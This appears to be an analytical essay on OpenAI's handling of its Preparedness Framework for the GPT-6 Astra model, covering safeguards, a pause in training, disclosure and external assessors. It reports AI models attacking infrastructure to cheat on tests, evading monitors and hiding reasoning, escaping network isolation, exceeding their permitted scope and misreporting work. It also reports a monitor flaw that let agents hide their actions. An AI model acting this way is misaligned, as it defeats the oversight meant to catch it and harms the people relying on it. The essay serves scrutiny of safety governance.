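The new controls included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and tools, and stronger encryption of the model's weights. OpenAI also monitored Astra's reasoning whenever the model acted as an agent, and promised to work with government agencies and selected AI safety organizations on testing it.

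By 18 August, OpenAI was moving paused workloads into more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment research. Mia Glaese, the vice-president for research and safety, told reporters that "people are unable to proceed with their workloads" until training runs met the requirements (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*).

### The evidence for the rating

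A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI based its finding on automated tests and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because OpenAI worried that some of the answers may have leaked into the training data, it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

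The experts' assessments probably mattered more. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and combined the flaws into complete attacks. Opening a file in the browser was enough for the attack to run commands on the computer.

This evidence is more direct than what OpenAI has for its biology ratings, which rely on proxies such as laboratory questions. Evaluators can let a model attack real software on an isolated computer, and if the attack works, that proves the model can carry it out. If nobody had reported the flaw it exploited, the model can't have succeeded by using leaked answers.

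The published evidence still doesn't quite establish the first condition. It covers one browser, one operating system and the test sets, while the condition requires "many" critical systems and flaws of all severity levels. OpenAI's summary also describes a model that works "without a person guiding each step", a weaker standard than the framework's "without human intervention". If a person chose the target and stepped in twice, the model could still meet the summary's standard but not the framework's.

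OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, and it had good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws. If it stretched the definition of Critical, it erred on the side of caution.

### Protection against misuse

OpenAI says its safeguards for a model rated Critical in cybersecurity must address both misuse and unauthorized actions by the model itself. It requires the misuse safeguards to "robustly prevent" malicious users from using Astra to attack well-protected targets or develop attacks on unknown flaws in critical systems.

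OpenAI kept its existing combination of refusals, classifiers and later detection, and improved the refusals most. On its cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts OpenAI considers risky.

A failure rate of 8.5% is about a fifth of Sol's 41%, but it would not by itself stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within eight tries. OpenAI relies on the classifiers and account bans to prevent this. Its 1 September post does not include a success rate for attacks on the whole system, the figure that would best support "robustly prevent".

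OpenAI also limited who could use Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities. It gave them first to a small group of testers and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a program for defensive security work. The 2025 framework describes this kind of trust-based access. Such access seems well suited to cybersecurity, where the people who most need a powerful tool for finding flaws are often professionals whom OpenAI can identify. OpenAI accepted that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work at first.

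OpenAI was still carrying out a new wave of red-teaming when it declared the safeguards sufficient on 1 September. Two days later, OpenAI reported in its safety overview that it had completed new rounds of automated red-teaming. Its conclusion would have been more convincing if it had finished the tests first, though they may well have confirmed what staff expected.

### Protection against the model itself

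To keep Astra from acting without authorization, OpenAI relied first on alignment training and then on monitoring that can stop a task. Astra-based models had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use before employees could use them widely as coding agents. According to the system card, the framework requires safeguards for internal deployment because of Astra's cyber capabilities and its ability to act autonomously. Astra therefore needed these safeguards even under the narrower reading of the framework that OpenAI had defended in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

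The alignment results looked good. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard or impossible hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol.

Most of these results compare Astra with its predecessor, Sol, which is not enough to judge the risk from a more dangerous model. If Astra misbehaves half as often as Sol but does ten times as much damage each time (a hypothetical figure), the expected harm is five times as high. The zero in the hacking test avoids this problem, but OpenAI designed that test around the Hugging Face incident, so the result is weaker evidence about other kinds of misbehavior.

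Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the alignment section of the system card to explain how the test relates to Astra's training and to add that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. The correction was welcome but would have been more useful before the release.

Monitoring is meant to catch what alignment training misses, but OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and it found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary text.

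This weakens the safeguards where OpenAI needs them to be independent. If alignment training failed and Astra started to pursue an aim of its own, it would have a reason to avoid the monitors without anyone telling it to, and the adversarial tests suggest that it would sometimes succeed. OpenAI's isolation and access controls would still limit the damage inside the company, but they offer less protection to customers, who give the model access to their own systems.

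UK AISI reported on 28 September that Astra had strayed from safety rules more often in testing than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, according to Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn*, a Vietnamese report based on AFP. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. They could both be right about their own tests, but the disagreement makes it harder to rely heavily on alignment when arguing for release.

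### Whether OpenAI halted development

Journalists took the framework to require a slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the framework as a commitment to pause at Critical, and said OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

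It is unclear, however, whether the two-week pause was the halt that the framework describes. OpenAI later wrote that after the Hugging Face incident it had paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to secure its training infrastructure. It announced the pause together with its concerns about Astra, but did not say when the pause began or ended. The company also told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically, so its reasons seem to have overlapped.

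OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet the new controls and let the rest continue. By 18 August, some training and evaluations met the requirements, but a significant number of workloads were still on hold.

Whether this broke the rule depends partly on when the rule took effect. OpenAI can argue that the halt applies once a model has reached Critical, and that it did not make this finding until 1 September. On 7 August it knew only that it could not rule Critical out. The text supports this reading, since it ties the halt to the threshold, and its sentence about forecasts requires only additional safeguards.

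However, this reading would let a company continue development until it confirmed the rating, which took 25 days for Astra. A rule meant to stop dangerous development should apply when the danger becomes likely, and OpenAI had already taken this approach when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution. Treating Astra as Critical from 7 August would have been consistent with that decision and would have required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified a standard.

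OpenAI has a better defense in how it handled each workload. The halt rule alone would let development resume as soon as OpenAI had specified a Critical standard, but the second rule also requires sufficient safeguards during development. In August, OpenAI allowed each workload to run only if it met the new controls. This was looser than the halt rule, because some work never stopped, but it was consistent with the second rule, because work that had stopped could not restart until it met the requirements, even after OpenAI had written them down.

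### Where the Critical standard is

OpenAI has not published a document called a Critical standard. Two of its posts contain something similar.

On 18 August, OpenAI described its security requirements for research involving Astra. They included strong isolation for any work that runs code written by a model, and network controls that should hold even if a model breaks through one of them. OpenAI applied its strictest controls to work with Astra and with models built for cybersecurity. It published this description after some work had resumed but ten days before it restarted the large training run.

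On 1 September, OpenAI added requirements for the safeguards under the heading "Safeguards required for critical capabilities". The requirements are two aims, to robustly prevent misuse and to rapidly detect and contain unauthorized actions. OpenAI published them four days after restarting the large run and two days before the release. The delay matters more for unauthorized actions, which can happen during training, than for misuse by customers, which could begin only with the release.

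The posts therefore specify some of what a Critical standard would contain, and OpenAI may have a fuller version that it has not published. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish one, but without the full standard, outsiders can't tell how the requirements for Critical differ from those for High. The announcement says Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, the same phrase OpenAI applies to High models. In 2025, AI Lab Watch was already "moderately worried" about the capability thresholds, especially in cybersecurity, and objected that the level of assurance was missing. That objection is stronger for Astra, because a safeguard failure would now give an attacker, or the model, access to much more dangerous abilities.

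The 2023 framework would have been harder to satisfy because it set limits on post-mitigation scores. OpenAI had good reasons to drop that scoring method, but it replaced a fixed limit with a standard it had not yet written for the most dangerous models.

The new controls also failed once within weeks. On 20 September, a research model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to get limited access to the internet, according to IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology site that summarized OpenAI's November post on managing risk. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. This was 23 days after it had restarted the large run, though IT Home doesn't say which run was involved.

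This second pause looks much more like the halt described in the framework than OpenAI's actions in August do. It covered training and evaluation of the most capable models, not only the workloads that fell short of new requirements. OpenAI also built a system that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. Both measures suggest that a complete halt was practical in August too, at least for a week or two.

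### What is known of SAG's part

Under the 2025 framework, SAG should have reviewed the evidence that Astra was Critical, judged whether its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk during development, and made another judgment before release. OpenAI doesn't mention any of these steps, a Capabilities Report or a Safeguards Report in its posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September or in the safety overview of 3 September.

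OpenAI writes that "we" could not rule out Critical and that "we" believe the safeguards are sufficient. SAG may have made both judgments, and "we" may just be the normal style of a company announcement. SAG may also have used the fast track for urgent risks, since OpenAI announced its first conclusion within a day of reaching it. But OpenAI does not say in the posts who decided which workloads could resume, or whether SAG agreed with the restart on 28 August.

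That restart was arguably a more important decision than the release, because a company can withdraw a released model but can't undo a model's escape during training. The framework gives SAG a clear role in recommending deployment but has less detail on who approves the next stage of training for a Critical model.

### The promised revision

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not do so. When it announced Astra's rating on 1 September, it linked the words "Preparedness Framework" to its page about the April 2025 version. The governance framework OpenAI published in May was a separate document, not a revision of it.

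OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It promised that the new version would bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment, and that the company would involve outside organizations as its approach developed. It gave no date for the new version and does not appear to have published one as of early December.

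OpenAI did not do what it had said it expected to do, but it did not clearly break a commitment, because "we expect" is weaker than "we will". Astra's results also arrived within a few days, and OpenAI may have wanted to learn from the Hugging Face incident before settling new rules. Still, it had 16 months between publishing the framework and first suspecting that Astra was Critical, and it had promised to review the text at least once a year. A review due by April 2026 would have been a natural time to write the missing standard. By then, OpenAI had been treating models as High in cybersecurity for two months.

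The delay also has some advantages. A standard written in April 2026 might have relied too much on isolation, which OpenAI now says it should not trust on its own. The stage-by-stage safety reviews OpenAI described in November also show that it has changed its practice faster than its policy.

But a description of current practice is easier to change than a policy. If OpenAI decided next spring that a stage needed no review, outsiders would have little to compare the decision with. A revised framework could settle the questions from the Astra case by stating whether a halt begins when staff cannot rule out a Critical rating or only when SAG confirms one, which work must stop, and who decides that the standard has been met.

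OpenAI has proposed that all developers prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, which is close to a rule of this kind. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want the first threshold to prioritize monitorability, which had declined in Astra. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to show that its safeguards were sufficient before Astra reached Critical. The 2025 framework requires sufficient safeguards during development only once a model has reached Critical, although it asks for some additional safeguards when OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach that level.

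### GPT-6.1 Astra

At the end of September, OpenAI decided not to release Astra's next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors in some respects. But according to Thanh Niên, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did not fully meet the requirements for staying within its permitted scope or for how it reported its work to users.

Both faults matter for a model with strong hacking abilities. An agent that goes beyond its permissions might break into a system to finish a task, and one that reports its work inaccurately might not tell the user about it. OpenAI could probably have launched a weaker model commercially with either fault, since its earlier agents had similar problems. The decision suggests that the company really had raised its requirements since the summer.

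It is also the clearest case so far in which OpenAI's safety process stopped a release. The August delays only postponed Astra's release. OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold when, by its own account, its September pause was already causing it to lose ground to competitors.

It's harder to say which part of the process stopped the release. In November, OpenAI explained only that it holds back models like GPT-6.1 Astra when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. SAG may have advised against the launch and OpenAI's leadership agreed. The safety team could also have withdrawn the model before SAG reviewed it, or leadership could have acted on its own. Jain's explanation refers to requirements on the model's behavior but doesn't mention SAG or a threshold in the Preparedness Framework.

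Which of these happened matters for the next difficult case. If SAG recommended the decision and leadership accepted it despite having to give something up, that would be good evidence that the advisory system works. If leadership decided without SAG, the outcome was just as safe this time, but it depended on people who could have chosen to launch.

On 17 November, about seven weeks after the decision, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the next models in the series. The card has separate sections on tests for Critical capability, the highest level, in cybersecurity and in biology. At that time, the framework still gave examples of safeguards only for High.

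## What system cards disclose and who else sees the reasoning

Outsiders learn most of what they know about the two reports from system cards, because OpenAI doesn't promise to publish the reports themselves. In section 5.2 of the 2025 framework, OpenAI promises to release the following for "major deployments":

- the scope of the testing
- the capability evaluations for each Tracked Category
- its reasoning for the deployment decision
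- any other context about the model that was decisive
- information about the safeguards, if the model is beyond a High threshold

The promise to give reasons is the broadest of these and the easiest to meet. A sentence stating that SAG reviewed the results and found the model below High would arguably be enough. OpenAI doesn't specifically promise to publish indicative thresholds, SAG's recommendation or the residual risk, although staff must assess residual risk in every Safeguards Report.

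OpenAI also allows itself to redact or summarize "where necessary", for example to protect intellectual property or safety. It doesn't promise to mark what it removes, so if a card contains no estimate of residual risk, readers can't tell whether OpenAI cut the estimate or never made one.

OpenAI sets no deadline for these disclosures and doesn't define "major". It is also unclear whether a model that only employees use could count. The research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so it had no launch, which is when OpenAI would normally have published a card.

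### Four system cards compared

The table shows how fully four system cards, published between April 2025 and September 2026, cover what SAG has to consider. "Summarized" means OpenAI describes an item without enough detail for a reader to check it.

| Content | o3 and o4-mini | GPT-5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation scores | Published | Published | Published | Published |
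| Test validity and other limitations | Published in part: scores are lower bounds, and sandbagging might go unnoticed | Published in part: no definitive evidence that the model is High in biology | Published in part: no robust test of long-range autonomy | Published in part: the model can sometimes evade monitors when told to |
| Routes to harm | Summarized | Summarized | Summarized for misuse | Summarized |
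| Safeguard efficacy | Published for ordinary refusals and jailbreaks; no Safeguards Report was due | Published for several layers | Summarized for misuse; no equivalent for misalignment | Published in part |
| Residual risk | Not required below High | Summarized | Summarized for misuse | Summarized |
| SAG's reasoning | Absent; verdict only | Summarized as OpenAI's reasons for release | Absent; conclusion on misuse only | Absent from the card's opening overview |

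The cards give the most detail about test scores, sometimes including the context readers need to interpret them. In the o3 card, OpenAI explains that o4-mini scored only 0.93 on refusing requests for extremist propaganda because the category had just 30 prompts, of which the model correctly refused 28.

The system cards vary in how much they disclose about indicative thresholds. The o3 card gives no thresholds that a reader could apply to the scores. The GPT-5.3-Codex card reports that the model passed the thresholds on three cybersecurity tests, and the gpt-oss model card gives one threshold figure for biology. No dissent within SAG appears to be public for any of the four models.

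OpenAI has sometimes volunteered bad news. In its *Path to Astra* post, published before Astra's release, OpenAI said it wanted to be transparent about the remaining risks, and it listed Astra's reduced monitorability among the seven most important things to know about the launch's safety. This disclosure is more useful than another high refusal score because readers learn which safeguard has weakened. But OpenAI doesn't say in that list how much weaker the safeguard could get before SAG would advise against a release.

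Cards can also change after publication, and Astra's card includes a dated change log (OpenAI, 2026). On 22 September, OpenAI recorded that it had updated some alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions. A week later, it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Under the framework, a significant change in how people can use a model may require new reports. OpenAI describes dots as built on existing model and agent capabilities, which suggests it thought the existing reports largely covered them.

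OpenAI does not appear to have published a full Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report for any model. The nearest equivalents are its summaries of the Safeguards Reports for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and the research paper on retraining gpt-oss. All three give much more detail on what staff tested than on how SAG reached its conclusions.

### The justification OpenAI has to document

Under its Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, OpenAI also writes a Safety and Security Model Report for each covered model, which records the results of its risk assessment and what it did to reduce the risks. OpenAI wrote the governance framework to meet California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

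Before OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risks, the governance framework requires staff to explain in writing why the risks are acceptable and to identify "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that explanation might no longer hold. The explanation draws on SAG's recommendations and, when available and appropriate, advice from outside experts.

This is closer to a safety case than anything the Preparedness Framework requires. Suppose staff justify releasing a model rated High in biology by arguing that its monitor catches most dangerous answers and that attackers need weeks of help. They might write that the argument fails if the monitor's catch rate drops below 80%, or if someone publishes a universal jailbreak that OpenAI can't fix within a week (both figures are invented). If either happened, staff would know they had to reconsider the release. A Safeguards Report could include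 such conditions as limitations, but OpenAI doesn't require it to.

For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI says it will update the Model Report after release if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further training that changes what the model can do, new uses that increase the risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI may also run lighter tests from time to time to decide whether to update the report. At its six-monthly check of the most capable models, it can decide not to update the report if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

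The Model Report also covers more kinds of risk. OpenAI assesses loss of control and harmful manipulation under the governance framework, although neither is a Tracked Category. It calls its work on manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may address those risks better than testing before release. The legal definitions depend on how much computing power was used to train a model, while the Preparedness Framework has no such cut-off. A small model with dangerous abilities could therefore need a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report but not a Model Report.

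OpenAI says it publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports at launch, but it does not promise to publish the justification or the conditions under which the justification would fail. The full document therefore matters most to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, which can demand it under the EU code. OpenAI doesn't name the office in its governance framework.

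California's law gives the public more information. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. In it, large developers, including OpenAI, must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far they involved outside evaluators. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety or cybersecurity, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. In section 5.2, OpenAI doesn't promise to describe what it removes. The law also requires developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models inside the company, but they don't have to publish these.

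The law requires OpenAI to summarize its assessments and their results, but not to publish its indicative thresholds or SAG's reasons, so a summary can still leave out most of the argument. How much OpenAI must disclose therefore depends largely on how much detail regulators expect in a summary.

Changes to the governance framework should be easier to follow than changes to the reasoning behind a release. OpenAI promises to publish material updates within 30 days, with a log of the reasons for them, and to assess the framework at least once a year. If it finds that it hasn't followed the EU code, it says it will write a plan to correct this, but it doesn't promise to publish the plan.

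### Readers in the company and in government

Inside OpenAI, SAG and company leadership can read the reports in full, the board committee can ask for them, and other employees can request a summary. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, formerly the US AI Safety Institute) and UK AISI, both government bodies, see evidence that most employees may never look at.

The US and UK government AI institutes had early access to o3 and o4-mini. The US institute tested cyber and biological capabilities. The UK institute also tested chemical capabilities, the models' ability to act autonomously and an early version of the safeguards. The o3 and o4-mini system card lists what the institutes tested but summarizes results only from private evaluators.

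OpenAI has since given examples of what such access can achieve. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT agent. CAISI first thought that the product's other protections would stop attackers from using them. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in.

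The episode is a good argument for outside testing, since someone who had stopped at the first result would have reported the two bugs as harmless. But OpenAI's examples are all tests of models and products. OpenAI doesn't mention the institutes reviewing a Capabilities Report or checking whether SAG drew the right conclusion from one. The agreements are also voluntary, so OpenAI could presumably end them.

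METR had similarly limited access to o3 and o4-mini. It had 15 days with earlier versions of the models, received a subset of OpenAI's internal results, and could ask for help interpreting the results of its own tests. METR concluded that testing a model after training can support only limited safety assurances, and suggested testing during development as well. In its later review of gpt-oss, METR saw more of OpenAI's method but still did not see the thresholds.

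OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says third-party assessments are meant to confirm safety claims or add evidence to them. An evaluator with access only to the model can check a claim such as "the model can't complete this network attack." To check the claim that a model is not High, the evaluator would also need to know what OpenAI means by High in practice, including which scores it would treat as a sign of High capability.

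### A trial run at OpenAI

In 2026 OpenAI began to let outside evaluators work on its premises. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examined the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, the two could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers used devices that never left the building.

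The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Another might have let OpenAI's Codex agents bypass security restrictions and act with all of the user's permissions. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

These results are directly relevant to a Safeguards Report for internal use. Staff could have cited the monitor's high catch rate as evidence that it would catch a misaligned agent, without knowing that an agent could hide from it. Outsiders found the flaw in only three weeks, although OpenAI was expanding the system at the time and might have found it later anyway.

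OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. They said they expected more transparency in future.

METR staff also took part in the separate investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three investigators initially had two days on site, and six in total after two more invitations. They had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Even extensive access is of limited use if reviewers don't have time to read the material.

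### Four embedded assessors

On 12 September, after Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access" to internal systems. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle was that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That seems reasonable for a flaw like the one in the monitoring system, which an agent or an attacker could exploit as soon as it became public.

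On 16 November, OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors. It said their work would also support its commitment to independent assessments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the US government and AI companies. Depending on what each assessment requires, the assessors can see some of the resources available to OpenAI's researchers, such as source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

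| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed; a second assessment, of monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
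| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Apollo's engagement is the longest of those with a stated length, with six people working at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists the four claims Apollo will assess: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behavior, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

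Each of these could be a premise in a Safeguards Report on misalignment, and Apollo will check them separately. If Apollo found that training had rewarded subversion but that OpenAI could reliably detect the reasoning behind it, SAG would know that the case for safety depended on the monitors. Outsiders usually can't see such a dependence from a system card.

The publication terms are better than those of the July trial. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

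Apollo's rule on conversations is stricter. If an employee tells Apollo that staff ignored a warning, for example, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI refused and how this limits the findings. Readers would learn that something was missing, but perhaps not that it concerned an ignored warning.

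Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. From early December, Transluce staff will have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from earlier training and tests, and OpenAI's safety case documentation. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace.

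OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other information that isn't public, and results about internal-only models will stay private. This leaves a large gap, because such models can be more capable than released ones and may run with fewer safeguards. The SSC will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take a dispute directly to the committee if raising it with OpenAI doesn't resolve it. The 2025 framework gives SAG no such route, so on paper Transluce, an outside group on a six-week visit, has a clearer way to reach the board than OpenAI's own safety advisers do.

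### How independent the assessors are

Critics agree that OpenAI has offered less access than Altman promised. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation.

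That last rule could do harm because an employee is unlikely to tell an outsider about a badly run test if the company will hear of it first, particularly after the dismissals around the start of October. Mikita Balesni, one of the dismissed researchers, wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why such talks were necessary after Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer.

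OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that there is a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's frontier assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims.

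Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, also objects that OpenAI often approves each member of the research teams. This seems reasonable, since these people will handle OpenAI's most sensitive models, and Transluce says the screening covers security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

 OpenAI's control over which employees the assessors can talk to is harder to defend, because it affects what they find out.

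For the two reports, the most important limit is that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. thezvi points this out, while considering the groups good choices and their investigations valuable. An assessor could therefore find serious faults in an alignment test without learning whether SAG relied on it. This may change with a second assessment of about eight weeks, which OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out in early 2027. It would include information on how evaluation results inform decisions about releasing models.

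### What OpenAI could publish safely

OpenAI has good reasons to keep parts of both reports private. A Capabilities Report on biology may contain test questions and model answers that would help someone make a weapon. A Safeguards Report may describe the kinds of requests that a monitor tends to miss. Publishing how staff trained or prompted a model could reveal trade secrets, and Reuters reported that AI companies also worry that evaluators might take such information to rivals.

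These reasons apply to much of the evidence but to little of the argument's structure. For a "not High" finding in biology, OpenAI could publish an outline like this invented one:

1. The threat model concerns novices with basic laboratory training.
2. Staff ran four tests and set the indicative threshold on each at the median expert's score.
3. The model scored below the threshold on three tests and above it on the fourth.
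4. SAG discounted the fourth result because a tenth of the questions had leaked into the training data.
5. Two of SAG's seven members disagreed and wanted a Deep Dive.

A reader of the outline could ask why one leaked question in ten was enough to dismiss a whole test, or whether the median expert was the right comparison for a novice. The outline allows this without naming a pathogen, reproducing a test question or revealing how OpenAI trained the model. METR asked for this kind of information when it requested that OpenAI state and justify its criteria for High.

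In a post on trustworthy third-party evaluations, OpenAI wrote that the most useful reports specify which claim an evaluation was designed to test. Readers of a system card would benefit from knowing this about OpenAI's own tests, and from knowing what result would have counted against each claim.

An outline of a Safeguards Report would need more care. If OpenAI revealed that its argument depended on banning users who ask many suspicious questions within a month, attackers would know to ask fewer. But the company has already disclosed that it expects a biological attacker to need weeks or months of help, and that one of its monitors caught 84% of dangerous content in a hard test. It evidently considers some of the argument's structure safe to publish. Publishing the required catch rate as well would give attackers little more than the 84% figure already does, and everyone else could see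 whether the monitor passed.

Publishing disagreements could make SAG's members less frank, though a count without names would reduce that problem. OpenAI may also worry about legal risk, because California prohibits misleading statements about compliance and a regulator could test more claims in a detailed argument than in a one-sentence verdict. The disclosure is useful to everyone else partly because they could test those claims too.

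Readers would still have to trust that an outline matched the full report. An outside assessor could compare the two and say publicly whether they matched, without revealing anything confidential. None of the assessments announced in November appears to include such a comparison, but the one that Transluce and OpenAI plan for 2027 could include one.
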